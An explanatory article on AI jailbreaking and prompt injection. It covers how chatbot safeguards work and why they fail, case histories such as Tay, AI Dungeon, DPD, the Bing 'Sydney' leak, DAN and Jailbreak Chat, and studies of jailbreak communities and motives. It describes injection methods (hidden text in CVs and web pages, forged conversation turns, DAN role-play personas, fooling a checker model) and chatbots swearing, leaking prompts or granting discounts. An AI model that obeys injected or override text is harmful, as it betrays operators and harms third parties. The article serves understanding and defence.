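# People who subvert or repurpose deployed AI systems: their history, their motives, and how developers and regulators respond

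## What it means to subvert or repurpose an AI system

A deployed AI system is a generative model that people can use through a product, such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface that other companies use to build products. Its developer decides in advance what it should refuse to do. Since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, some people have worked to get past those refusals, and others have put the systems to unplanned uses, such as having a parcel company's help-desk chatbot write verse. Their motives range from amusement to fraud. Their acts also vary more than the word "jailbreaking" suggests, and many of the disputes about them are mainly about who bears the harm and who gave permission.

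### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Every chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage it rarely refuses anything. Refusal comes mostly from safety training, in which the developer adjusts the model on examples of requests and preferred answers until it reliably declines dangerous requests. In a running log of jailbreaks, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT. It describes a safety-training method from early 2023 in which one chatbot attacked another and researchers added the successful attacks to the training data, hoping ChatGPT would learn to ignore them.

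The system prompt, which comes next, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt for Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web. Willison records instructions to refuse tasks involving weapons, gambling, alcohol or song lyrics, to ask the user before completing a purchase, and never to name real people in photographs. A shop that builds a chatbot on another firm's model also writes a system prompt, so its bot runs under two sets of rules, one from each firm.

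Many developers add classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block the ones they score as dangerous. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a design whose classifier scores the answer token by token, so it can cut off a harmful reply partway through. The last layer is the terms of service, a contract that gives the company grounds to close an account after misuse but does not stop any particular message.

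No developer relies on one of these alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the combination "defence-in-depth". It found that training against attacks had improved during 2025, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time.

### Why the refusals can fail

Unlike ordinary software, language models don't keep commands separate from the material they act on. The system prompt, the user's message and any email or web page that the application fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should follow. Developers tag the parts to show where each came from, but the tags are also tokens in that sequence, and only training makes the model give one part more authority than another.

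Giles Thomas (2025) describes a harmless demonstration from March 2023. Thomas asked ChatGPT to think of a number between one and five, then sent a single message containing an invented continuation of the game, including the chatbot's replies, in which Thomas guessed correctly. The message ended by asking who had won. Both versions of ChatGPT that Thomas tried said that Thomas had won, without distinguishing the conversation that had taken place from the one that Thomas had typed out.

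Later models have a subtler form of the same weakness. In research that Willison reviewed in June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its tags. Models tended to treat text that imitated their private reasoning as their own. When the researchers reworded such text to remove the resemblance but keep the meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

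Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because inside the model there is no line between instruction and data, "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and restricting what the system can do when they do.

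The test results mostly bear out that caution, though they need careful comparison because they measure different things. In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had almost no reported successful attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke the majority more than 90% of the time. Human participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. In Anthropic's trial of its classifiers, by contrast, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across most or all forbidden subjects. To succeed in the trial, a method had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one that did, despite a prize of up to $15,000. Willison objected that this standard favoured the defender,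 as a method that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. It seems that layers of defence can make a broad, dependable break very difficult, but do much less to rule out a single bad answer.

### Five activities that share a name

The terms "hacker" and "jailbreak" are older than chatbots. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960, a "hacker" was a playful tinkerer, and the model railway club's 1959 dictionary described a hack as an undertaking with no constructive purpose. By 1963 the student newspaper was writing about "telephone hackers" who disrupted phone services, and after the film *WarGames* (1983) and a run of publicised arrests, most people took the word to mean an intruder. Security firms began hiring from the same circles during the 1990s, and in 2016 the US Department of Defense ran a bug bounty, a standing offer to outsiders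 who report faults under set rules. The word "hacker" is still used for explorers, intruders and paid testers. "Jailbreak" may go back to the Unix "jail", a closed-off part of a computer's file system, but it got its modern sense from owners of iPhones and PlayStation Portables who removed the manufacturer's limits to run software of their choice (US copyright rules came to permit this for phones). Sony sued George Hotz in 2011 for doing the same to the PlayStation 3. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because a phone's owner alters something they have bought, whereas most chatbot users send messages to a model on a company's computers.

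Jailbreaking an AI system means giving it one or more inputs that get the model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Users usually do this through their own accounts, without the developer's permission. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the subject, considers the most common result to be a "screenshot attack", in which someone coaxes out an embarrassing answer and the company suffers bad publicity. In the worst case, the model helps a user commit a crime they could not otherwise have managed, and third parties are harmed. Willison knew of no real instance of this in March 2024, but that observation needs to be checked against later evidence.

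Prompt injection is an attack on an application rather than on the model beneath it. Willison, who popularised the term in 2022, says an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application combines a trusted prompt from its developer with untrusted text from somebody else. The untrusted text may come from the user, as when someone gets a translation app to answer like a pirate. It may also come from a person with no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. This deceives the recruiter, who never agreed to let a CV direct the software, and also harms the other candidates. The potential harm grows with what the application can do. An assistant that can read and send email could forward its owner's password resets to a stranger because an incoming message contained an instruction to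 do so.

Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. According to Willison, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection in January 2024. NIST's later wording is close to Willison's. Its *prompt injection* entry, drawn from a 2025 document, describes an attack that "exploits the concatenation of untrusted input" with a prompt from a more trusted party. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts how its writer changed position after Willison and other specialists argued online about whether a new trick with invisible text counted as prompt injection.

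The distinction has practical consequences. If a company buys a filter trained on known jailbreaks, the filter may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through a polite instruction to forward the sales figures, because nothing in the instruction looks forbidden. Willison points out that the owner of a digital assistant needs protection from prompt injection whatever they think of safety filters, though people who dislike such filters sometimes dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue. The categories still overlap, because some safety rules are in the model's training and others are only in the system prompt. A user who overrides the system prompt with an injection may therefore also jailbreak the product.

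Red teamers use the same techniques to find faults and have them fixed, usually with the developer's consent. Anthropic, for example, invited the 183 people who attacked its classifiers. Such an exercise harms nobody as long as the findings reach people who can fix the fault before they reach people who would exploit it. Outsiders who test a system uninvited and then report the result are harder to classify. They share a red teamer's purpose but lack permission, and the company cannot easily distinguish them from jailbreakers in its logs.

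Altering an open-weight model is different because anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. Some people change them so that the model stops refusing requests, and call the result an uncensored model. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that researchers had done this to models from Meta and Google within minutes on consumer hardware. The researchers were working on their own copies, so the companies had no account to close and no classifier to block them. Such changes are often permitted, although some licences forbid certain uses. Any harm falls on the people the altered model is later used against, and the developer has almost no way of noticing. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Its 2026 edition, as summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development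 (IISD), found misuse of open-weight models harder both to prevent and to trace.

In LLMjacking, or stolen access, a thief uses another person's paid or private access to a model, generally with stolen credentials. The account holder is billed for the use and may be blamed for it. Neither the account holder nor the provider would have given permission. The thief may also jailbreak the model, but LLMjacking doesn't require this, and the model may behave exactly as its developer intended.

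### Three requests to a shop's chatbot

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and a customer persuades it to write a rude poem, reveal its system prompt, or promise a refund. Something close to each of these has happened.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician looking for a parcel, could not get the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to put him through to a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that Beauchamp asked for a joke, then a poem about the bot's failings, then some swearing, and got all three. DPD blamed a system update and switched the AI component off. The poem looks like simple repurposing, since there is no reason for a model's safety training to forbid such a poem and DPD never said that it had instructed the bot to refuse. The swearing went further,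 because the bot had first said that its rules prohibited it. The transcript alone doesn't show where that rule came from. If it was in DPD's system prompt, Beauchamp's text overrode the operator's instructions and the episode was a mild prompt injection. If it came from the model's training, the episode was a jailbreak. In either case, DPD was the only party harmed and the only one whose permission was missing.

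Getting the bot to recite its system prompt is prompt injection if the shop told it to keep the text private. The harm depends on what the prompt contains. Rehberger's copy of the Operator prompt did no obvious harm, and Willison found it more informative than OpenAI's official documentation. But a leak would harm a shop that had put a staff discount code in its prompt.

The definitions matter most for the refund case, because a chatbot can promise money without anyone subverting it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and awarded Moffatt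 C$650.88 in damages. Because Moffatt had asked an honest question and believed the answer, this was a malfunction rather than any of the five activities.

Unlike Moffatt's case, a British shopkeeper's story from February 2026, known only from the owner's Reddit post, describes subversion. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking the shop's chatbot into a discount and then into raising it, until it reached 80% and the bot produced a coupon code. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that businesses should generally stand by what their chatbots promise, because they chose to deploy them and customers cannot check what a bot may offer. The argument is persuasive for someone in Moffatt's position, but it depends on reasonable reliance, which is hard to claim after an hour of pressure. If the owner's instructions excluded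 discounts, the customer overrode them at the owner's expense, which fits prompt injection even if each message read like ordinary haggling. The loss stayed small because the shop's ordering system did not recognise the code. The customer instead paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box, and the owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The ordering system is conventional software outside the model, which is where David C recommends putting important limits.

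## How the practice grew from pranks to organised testing, 2016 to 2026

### Tay and AI Dungeon

In March 2016, years before Ashley Beauchamp got DPD's chatbot to write a poem, Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to post offensive remarks. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's research arm and its Bing search team had launched the experimental chatbot, Tay, with its own Twitter account. Tay imitated the conversation of a 19-year-old woman and, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, used people's replies to refine what it said to others. Within hours it was repeating racially charged remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised two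 days after the launch and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee described the attackers only as "a subset of people" and did not say how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If so, Microsoft had let anonymous strangers supply some of the bot's training. The attack on Tay was closer to vandalism of a shared object than jailbreaking ChatGPT is, because a jailbreak changes the answers in one person's conversation and leaves the model as it was.

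The players who fought over AI Dungeon in 2021 were a much more settled group. Latitude, a startup in Utah, had released the game in December 2019. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) describes how players typed an action or a line of dialogue and a language model from OpenAI wrote what happened next. A hundred thousand people played in the first week, and Utah Business put the number at over a million six weeks later. In 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude a more powerful model. In a passage of Simonite's report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one veteran player called the improvement in storytelling "heavenly" and said the new model also handled sexual themes more inventively. Some players had a writing group for adult fiction.

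In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid them, and Latitude agreed with the change. According to Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which excluded sex and fantasy violence altogether. Latitude rushed out its own that April. The filter blocked harmless phrases, including one about an "8-year-old laptop" that TechSpot reported, and banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff also began reading private stories, because OpenAI required manual checks. Players protested on Reddit and Twitter, and the game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

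The players had a better case than the subject matter suggests. They discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later found more in OpenAI's underlying model. Some people had therefore lost their accounts over passages the software wrote. Latitude stopped the manual checks in August 2021. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it also agreed with OpenAI that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. The company now says it never moderates unpublished single-player stories.

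Most of this was protest, not evasion, though AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* reports that one person entered Latitude's systems for several days that April and later called the intrusion a proof of concept. Still, the quarrel introduced a complaint that jailbreakers would soon repeat, that crude filters punish people who want nothing harmful. It also took place on forums where users of one AI product could share information and act together.

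### Prompt injection gets a name

People who built software took the next step. On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted several experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers could then pay to use through a programming interface. In the simplest one, Goodside told the model to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that order and produce a taunt. The model produced the taunt. Goodside also tried a longer order warning that the text might contain tricks, and the model still followed the instruction in the passage.

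A day later, Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he pointed out that companies were already selling products built like Goodside's translator. The same trick could make a product reveal its system prompt, which a startup might regard as its main trade secret. According to an answer on Stack Exchange, the model Goodside used had no safety filter, so none of this was jailbreaking. Prompt injection began as an engineering problem, and the first people to take an interest were developers worried about their own products.

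People proposed remedies at once, and others broke them. Goodside suggested enclosing the customer's text in a strict quotation format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that escaped it. Several people suggested having a second model check whether an injection had happened. Marco Buono wrote an input that also told the checker to report that nothing was wrong, and it did.

The joke reached the public on 15 September, when a recruitment startup released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Twitter users got the bot to reveal that its instructions were to be positive about remote work. They also got it to announce that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The next day, the electronics and hacking site Hackaday (2022) introduced the technique to its readers. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022),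 Willison wrote that his amusement had given way to "genuine concern" because he had no reliable fix to offer.

### ChatGPT and DAN

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users posted ways around its refusals the same day. Goodside's experiments had required some familiarity with a developer's tool, but anyone could use ChatGPT, a free website with a text box. Many newcomers gathered on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where members voted on one another's posts.

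The forum's best-known product was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a different AI that had no rules. Its origin is disputed. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) credits an electrical engineering student who posted as walkerspider, while Know Your Meme attributes the first guide to another user, Seabout, on 15 December 2022. Walkerspider told Getahun that other members had been making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and that DAN was meant to be neutral. Creating it took about an hour and a half of testing. Other users then revised the prompt and numbered their versions. David Blunk wrote DAN 3.0, and a user called SessionGloomy added a points system that threatened the character with death if it slipped back into ordinary ChatGPT. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the prompt would get past the filters and how popular the post would be compared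 with those of other DAN makers.

One DAN's answers included a claim that it could read human thoughts. When a user asked another to break OpenAI's guidelines, its answer was that it would "endorse violence and discrimination". The DAN makers who spoke to Getahun generally wanted some filters but thought the current ones too strict. OpenAI changed the filters as new versions of DAN appeared, and Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, argued that users were helping the company build its guardrails by supplying examples.

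Earlier tricks had mostly been one person's discovery, but DAN was a block of text that anyone could copy, paste and improve without technical knowledge. A jailbreak could therefore spread and stay in use after its author lost interest.

### The Bing Chat leak

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Within two days Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, had used prompt injection to obtain its system prompt. The blogger Shawn Wang had already exposed the prompts behind the writing assistant of the software firm Notion, as The Decoder noted, but Bing was among the most heavily promoted products of the largest companies. The lines that Willison (2023) copied out gave the chatbot's internal name as Sydney and barred it from revealing this. Other lines barred it from writing jokes or poems for influential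 politicians and required it to refuse anyone who asked for its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

At first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real, because a language model can invent plausible rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* raised that possibility. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained matching text by posing as an OpenAI developer, according to MSPoweruser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack*, but two similar answers from the same model are not conclusive. Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, later confirmed that the rules were genuine and called them "part of an evolving list of controls", BGR reported.

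Microsoft responded calmly to the leak, treating the name Sydney as a leftover from an older chat feature. Roulston explained that the company had been testing that feature in India since late 2020. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 post on Microsoft's own support forum in which a user in India quoted Sydney as saying "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the exchange, but the quoted reply resembled the hostile ones that users of the new Bing were now publishing.

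Those replies worried Microsoft more. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the preview's first week, the company explained that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could be "prompted/provoked" into an unsuitable tone, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Microsoft also said that it had not "entirely" foreseen people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It then capped conversations at five turns each and 50 turns a day, as TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'* reported. The cap also restricted people who wanted long conversations but had not provoked the chatbot.

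It could not help with an attack from outside the conversation either. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put false details on his personal web page in white text that visitors would not see but a search engine would read. A day or two later, Bing's chatbot listed Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary malevolent AI from a well-known thought experiment, among Riedl's friends. Riedl had copied the method from Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. The joke was harmless, but it worked the same way as the job applicant's hidden line in a CV.

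### Jailbreak Chat and Alex Albert

By early 2023, working jailbreaks were scattered over Reddit threads, tweets and chat servers. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes the people who used them as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, began collecting the prompts that year on a website, Jailbreak Chat. Anyone could submit a prompt, which was posted after a brief check, and logged-in users voted on whether it worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed the rankings from archived copies of the site, explains that prompts were sorted by upvotes minus downvotes and that users could change their votes. A prompt could therefore fall in the rankings after OpenAI blocked it.

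OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and said that it had stronger restrictions than its predecessors. Two days later Albert tweeted a jailbreak for it, developed from an idea by someone called Vaibhav, and showed the model explaining how to hack a computer. The tweet had over 1.4 million views within a week. After many people asked why anyone would do this, Albert (2023) replied in a newsletter, *Report #5*, that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find more kinds of attack than ten researchers in a laboratory, and that it was better to find them now than when models were far more powerful. Albert also wanted to show what safety training had changed, since OpenAI had published only some of the guidelines it gave to the people who rated its model's answers. Albert added that jailbreaks were "flashy", so they could interest people who would never read a technical forum.

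Some readers objected that Albert should have told OpenAI first. Albert answered that the company already knew about many of these weaknesses, and that Vaibhav had tried to contact it about this one weeks earlier. Albert thought a flaw that exposed users' private data was different and should always be reported to OpenAI in confidence. That distinction is reasonable for a model that can do little damage, but Albert argued on the assumption that the worst answers a jailbreak can produce would become more harmful.

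OpenAI did not make clear whether it would welcome or punish jailbreakers. Greg Brockman, its president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models", adding that the company was considering a bounty programme. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to test the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently sent prompts that broke its rules.

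Albert was working for Anthropic less than six months after starting a public collection of jailbreaks. An appearance on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in the spring of 2023 led to conversations with people at several AI companies, including Anthropic, as Albert recalled in the podcast's *Claude Interpreter*. Albert announced the new job on 30 June in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (2023). The full title was "prompt engineer and librarian", and the work included evaluating Anthropic's models and helping large customers write their prompts. Albert later took charge of the company's relations with outside developers and now leads a team called Claude Relations, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. Albert had made the jailbreak site's code public in April, and new prompts apparently stopped appearing after May, although Piet and colleagues date the end of its maintenance to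 2024.

### Measuring the early communities

Most of what is known about the size of this scene in 2023 comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gathered prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Discord is a chat service divided into servers that people join by invitation. The researchers chose the servers by searching a directory for "ChatGPT", inspecting the 20 largest results and keeping those with channels for collecting prompts. On Reddit and Discord, they relied mainly on the labels users gave their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", then extracted the prompts and reviewed them by hand. Three people independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

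The collection contained 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, and 1,405 of them (about 9%) were jailbreaks. The websites supplied 509 of the jailbreaks, Discord 469, Reddit 425 and the public datasets two. Among the websites, FlowGPT, a general site for sharing prompts, supplied 405, while the well-known Jailbreak Chat supplied only 79.

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 across three servers in 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. The study had no access to private groups, so these figures cover only part of the activity, and an account does not necessarily represent one person.

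Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. For every pair of jailbreaks, the researchers counted how many characters one would have to change to turn one into the other. They then linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find the clusters. DAN and its close variants formed one cluster. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts.

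Larger clusters tended to last longer. The small clusters lasted 42 days on average, and only two accounts shared them, on two sources. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts and seven sources. The basic DAN cluster first appeared in the data on 8 January 2023 and last appeared on 11 October, 276 days later. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread the prompts that worked and abandoned the rest. That is plausible, but a cluster with more prompts also has more chances to include an early and a late one, so size alone may explain part of the difference.

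Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks posted each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. New kinds of jailbreak had usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, but now some appeared only on FlowGPT. The researchers attribute the shift to sites that let users package a jailbreak with a model, so that visitors could use it without copying anything. One cluster of jailbreaks, which the paper calls "Anarchy", took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Discord users asked other members in comments to keep its prompts off public sites so that companies would not notice them.

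A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the largest clusters on questions about 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules covered. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, mostly because it gave financial advice or helped with political lobbying despite the rules. With a jailbreak it answered 69% on average, and the best prompt succeeded almost every time. The effect was clearer on illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%. The June version resisted jailbreaks hardly any better, so for most of 2023 someone could find a months-old jailbreak on a public page and expect it to work. In November the average fell to 10%, and most of the old prompts failed nearly every time, although small wording changes restored much of the best prompt's effect.

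Piet and colleagues found a compatible result when they studied how to detect jailbreaks. They trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month of their data and tested it on the following nine. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which is a real decline in performance but suggests that jailbreaks did not change completely every week. A detector retrained weekly on its own judgements kept up with the changes. However, the team simulated the daily flow of jailbreaks partly from votes on Albert's site, and included only general-purpose, handwritten prompts that worked in a single message. Attacks spread over a long conversation, or passed around privately, may have changed much faster.

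### After the open forums

Public interest kept growing after the study ended. Shen and colleagues had counted 13,500 accounts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the Reddit forum devoted to the practice, but it had more than 229,000 users when Reddit shut it down in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the site's normal use but did not say what the members had done. Some users suspected that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to supply data to AI companies, but they had no direct evidence. At about the same time, X, formerly Twitter, published terms that forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection from 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb thought the two companies' actions looked coordinated, though similar timing is weak evidence of that.

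Many of the displaced Reddit users moved to Discord. This partly reversed the movement of jailbreaks onto open websites that Shen and colleagues had seen in 2023. The community also became harder to study, because a researcher can search a public forum years later but has to be let into a Discord server. Companies that look for new jailbreaks in their users' posts have the same difficulty.

By 2026 the people who had once shared a handful of forums had largely split into separate groups. Hobbyists swap prompts on Discord servers, and some follow well-known jailbreakers such as Pliny the Liberator. Paid testers work for AI companies or collect bounties from them. Others enter competitions such as HackAPrompt or the contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Criminals sell jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

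## The case that it is play and curiosity

Many of the hobbyists who swap jailbreaks do it because they enjoy it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them told Inie, Stray and Derczynski, whose *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025) is the main interview study of such people. Chatbots are new and strange, their makers can't fully predict them, and anyone who can write a sentence can experiment on them. The usual reward is a silly or shocking answer that nobody else has to read. On this view, jailbreaking belongs with the purposeless "hacks" of MIT's model railway club, or with cracking the copy protection on games, which Inie and colleagues describe as a cat-and-mouse hobby that many people pursued without seeking money.

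### Twenty-eight interviews

The three researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. The group included professors, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google.

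The researchers used grounded theory, a method for subjects that have been little studied. They labelled passages in the interviews, sorted the labels into groups and built an explanation from them, rather than testing a hypothesis. They began the analysis with the first interview so that early conversations could change later ones. After one interview, they realised that they should ask people to share their screens and attack a model live. They stopped interviewing when new conversations added little. By then, they had nearly 27 hours of video, in which they marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 different labels.

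The interviewees had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and only two jailbreaking, while others offered "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". The researchers settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave the activity five defining traits:

- It is limit-seeking, because people try to make a model do what its creators did not want.
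- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, meaning that people write the prompts themselves instead of having software generate them.
- It is a team effort, even among strangers, because they publish their prompts and build on one another's.
- It calls for an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

This use of "red teaming" is broader than the usual one, since some of these people didn't particularly want anything fixed. They did work as a team, though. One interviewee estimated that the active scene was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which everyone keeps playing with the same idea. Another, who had written a popular blog post about jailbreaks, was anxious to explain that most of its examples were other people's.

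### Enjoyment, worry and an audience

Inie and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motives, such as interest or pleasure in the activity itself, from extrinsic ones, such as pay. Most of the people they interviewed had mainly intrinsic motives and attacked models in their own time.

Curiosity and fun were the most common intrinsic motives. One person described falling into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and spending an hour or two on a question they had not planned to ask. Another asked a model for a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax. The model refused but wrote a scene in which the two discussed their feelings in the woods and hugged, which the interviewee found much funnier. Some people set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips, and one person gave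 these challenges to friends and family as a game.

The study also counts concern as an intrinsic motive. One interviewee wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the company's models under control, because "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". But someone who jailbreaks a model to warn people wants a result, which sounds extrinsic by the study's own definition, and the motive fits better with the argument that jailbreaking serves the public. So the finding that most people had intrinsic motives does not quite mean that most were playing.

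The researchers found that extrinsic motives included work and social credit. A few interviewees were professional testers, and one who was not said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* and reached about 100,000 people with the result. Intrinsic and extrinsic motives are hard to separate here. A former improv comedian told the researchers that publishing the results and answering the replies was part of the play. The Reddit user who made a version of DAN partly to see how popular it would be may have felt the same.

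Publishing a technique also tends to stop it from working, which spoils the fun, as the DAN makers had found. Several techniques that interviewees demonstrated no longer worked by the time the study appeared. Some interviewees complained that the models were becoming dull as well as safer. One said the models had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition", meaning that their prose was so bland it no longer seemed natural.

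### Fortresses and demons

The researchers collected the metaphors that interviewees used for the models, hoping to learn how these people understood what they were doing. The most common was the fortress, with its walls, guards and back doors. Interviewees also spoke of pushing a model into a corner, steering it like a vehicle or bending it like a material.

Others preferred the language of magic, calling prompts spells and models demons. One of them traced this to group chats on Twitter and to a standing joke that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science. This person rejected the word "toolbox" for their techniques, because people usually know what a tool does, while a jailbreaker has something more like a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. The study's title comes from the same interview and refers to how the user's opening text "summons" a character or a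 scene, which the user then tries to make obey.

The interviewee thought the magical language also kept people honest, by reminding them that they were "just messing around with things you don't understand" and shouldn't believe their own hype. Magic fits play better than the fortress metaphor does, because a fortress has an owner trying to keep people out. The fortress metaphor came up most often, so many interviewees evidently knew they were crossing a boundary somebody had set. One talked of subjugating AI agents, then asked the researchers not to attribute the remark by name.

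### How far "non-malicious" can be trusted

By their own account, none of the 28 interviewees wanted to hurt anyone or break the law. That is believable, but it is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. The researchers looked for people who published their work openly, then for others whom those people recommended. A fraudster has good reasons to stay out of such a sample. The researchers also admit that an interviewee would be unlikely to tell them about a crime.

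More seriously, the study's definition rules out malice in advance. Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as "inherently non-malicious" and exclude jailbreaking that people do not share openly. Someone who quietly used one of the same prompts to write scam emails would therefore not count as a red teamer. Lack of malice was part of how the researchers chose their subject, not something they discovered by comparing harmless jailbreakers with harmful ones. Grounded theory is also not meant for estimating how common a motive is, and the paper mostly avoids counts, using "most" for anything over 14 people.

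The researchers were also close to their subjects. They invited one interviewee to help analyse the interviews, apparently Stray, who is thanked in the acknowledgements as a participant. This brought useful knowledge but made the analysis somewhat less detached.

People can cause harm without malice. The paper gives the example of Robert Tappan Morris, whose self-spreading program brought down the early internet in 1988 and who wrote it "simply to see if it could be done". One interviewee drew a distinction that seems right. If a private chatbot is rude to the person who provoked it, "who cares, right?" But if strangers can trick a social media bot into insulting other people, they are using it to troll those people. The same interviewee had once explained prompt injection to an acquaintance, who tried it on a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and the site began producing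 pictures of beheadings.

### Asking a wider group

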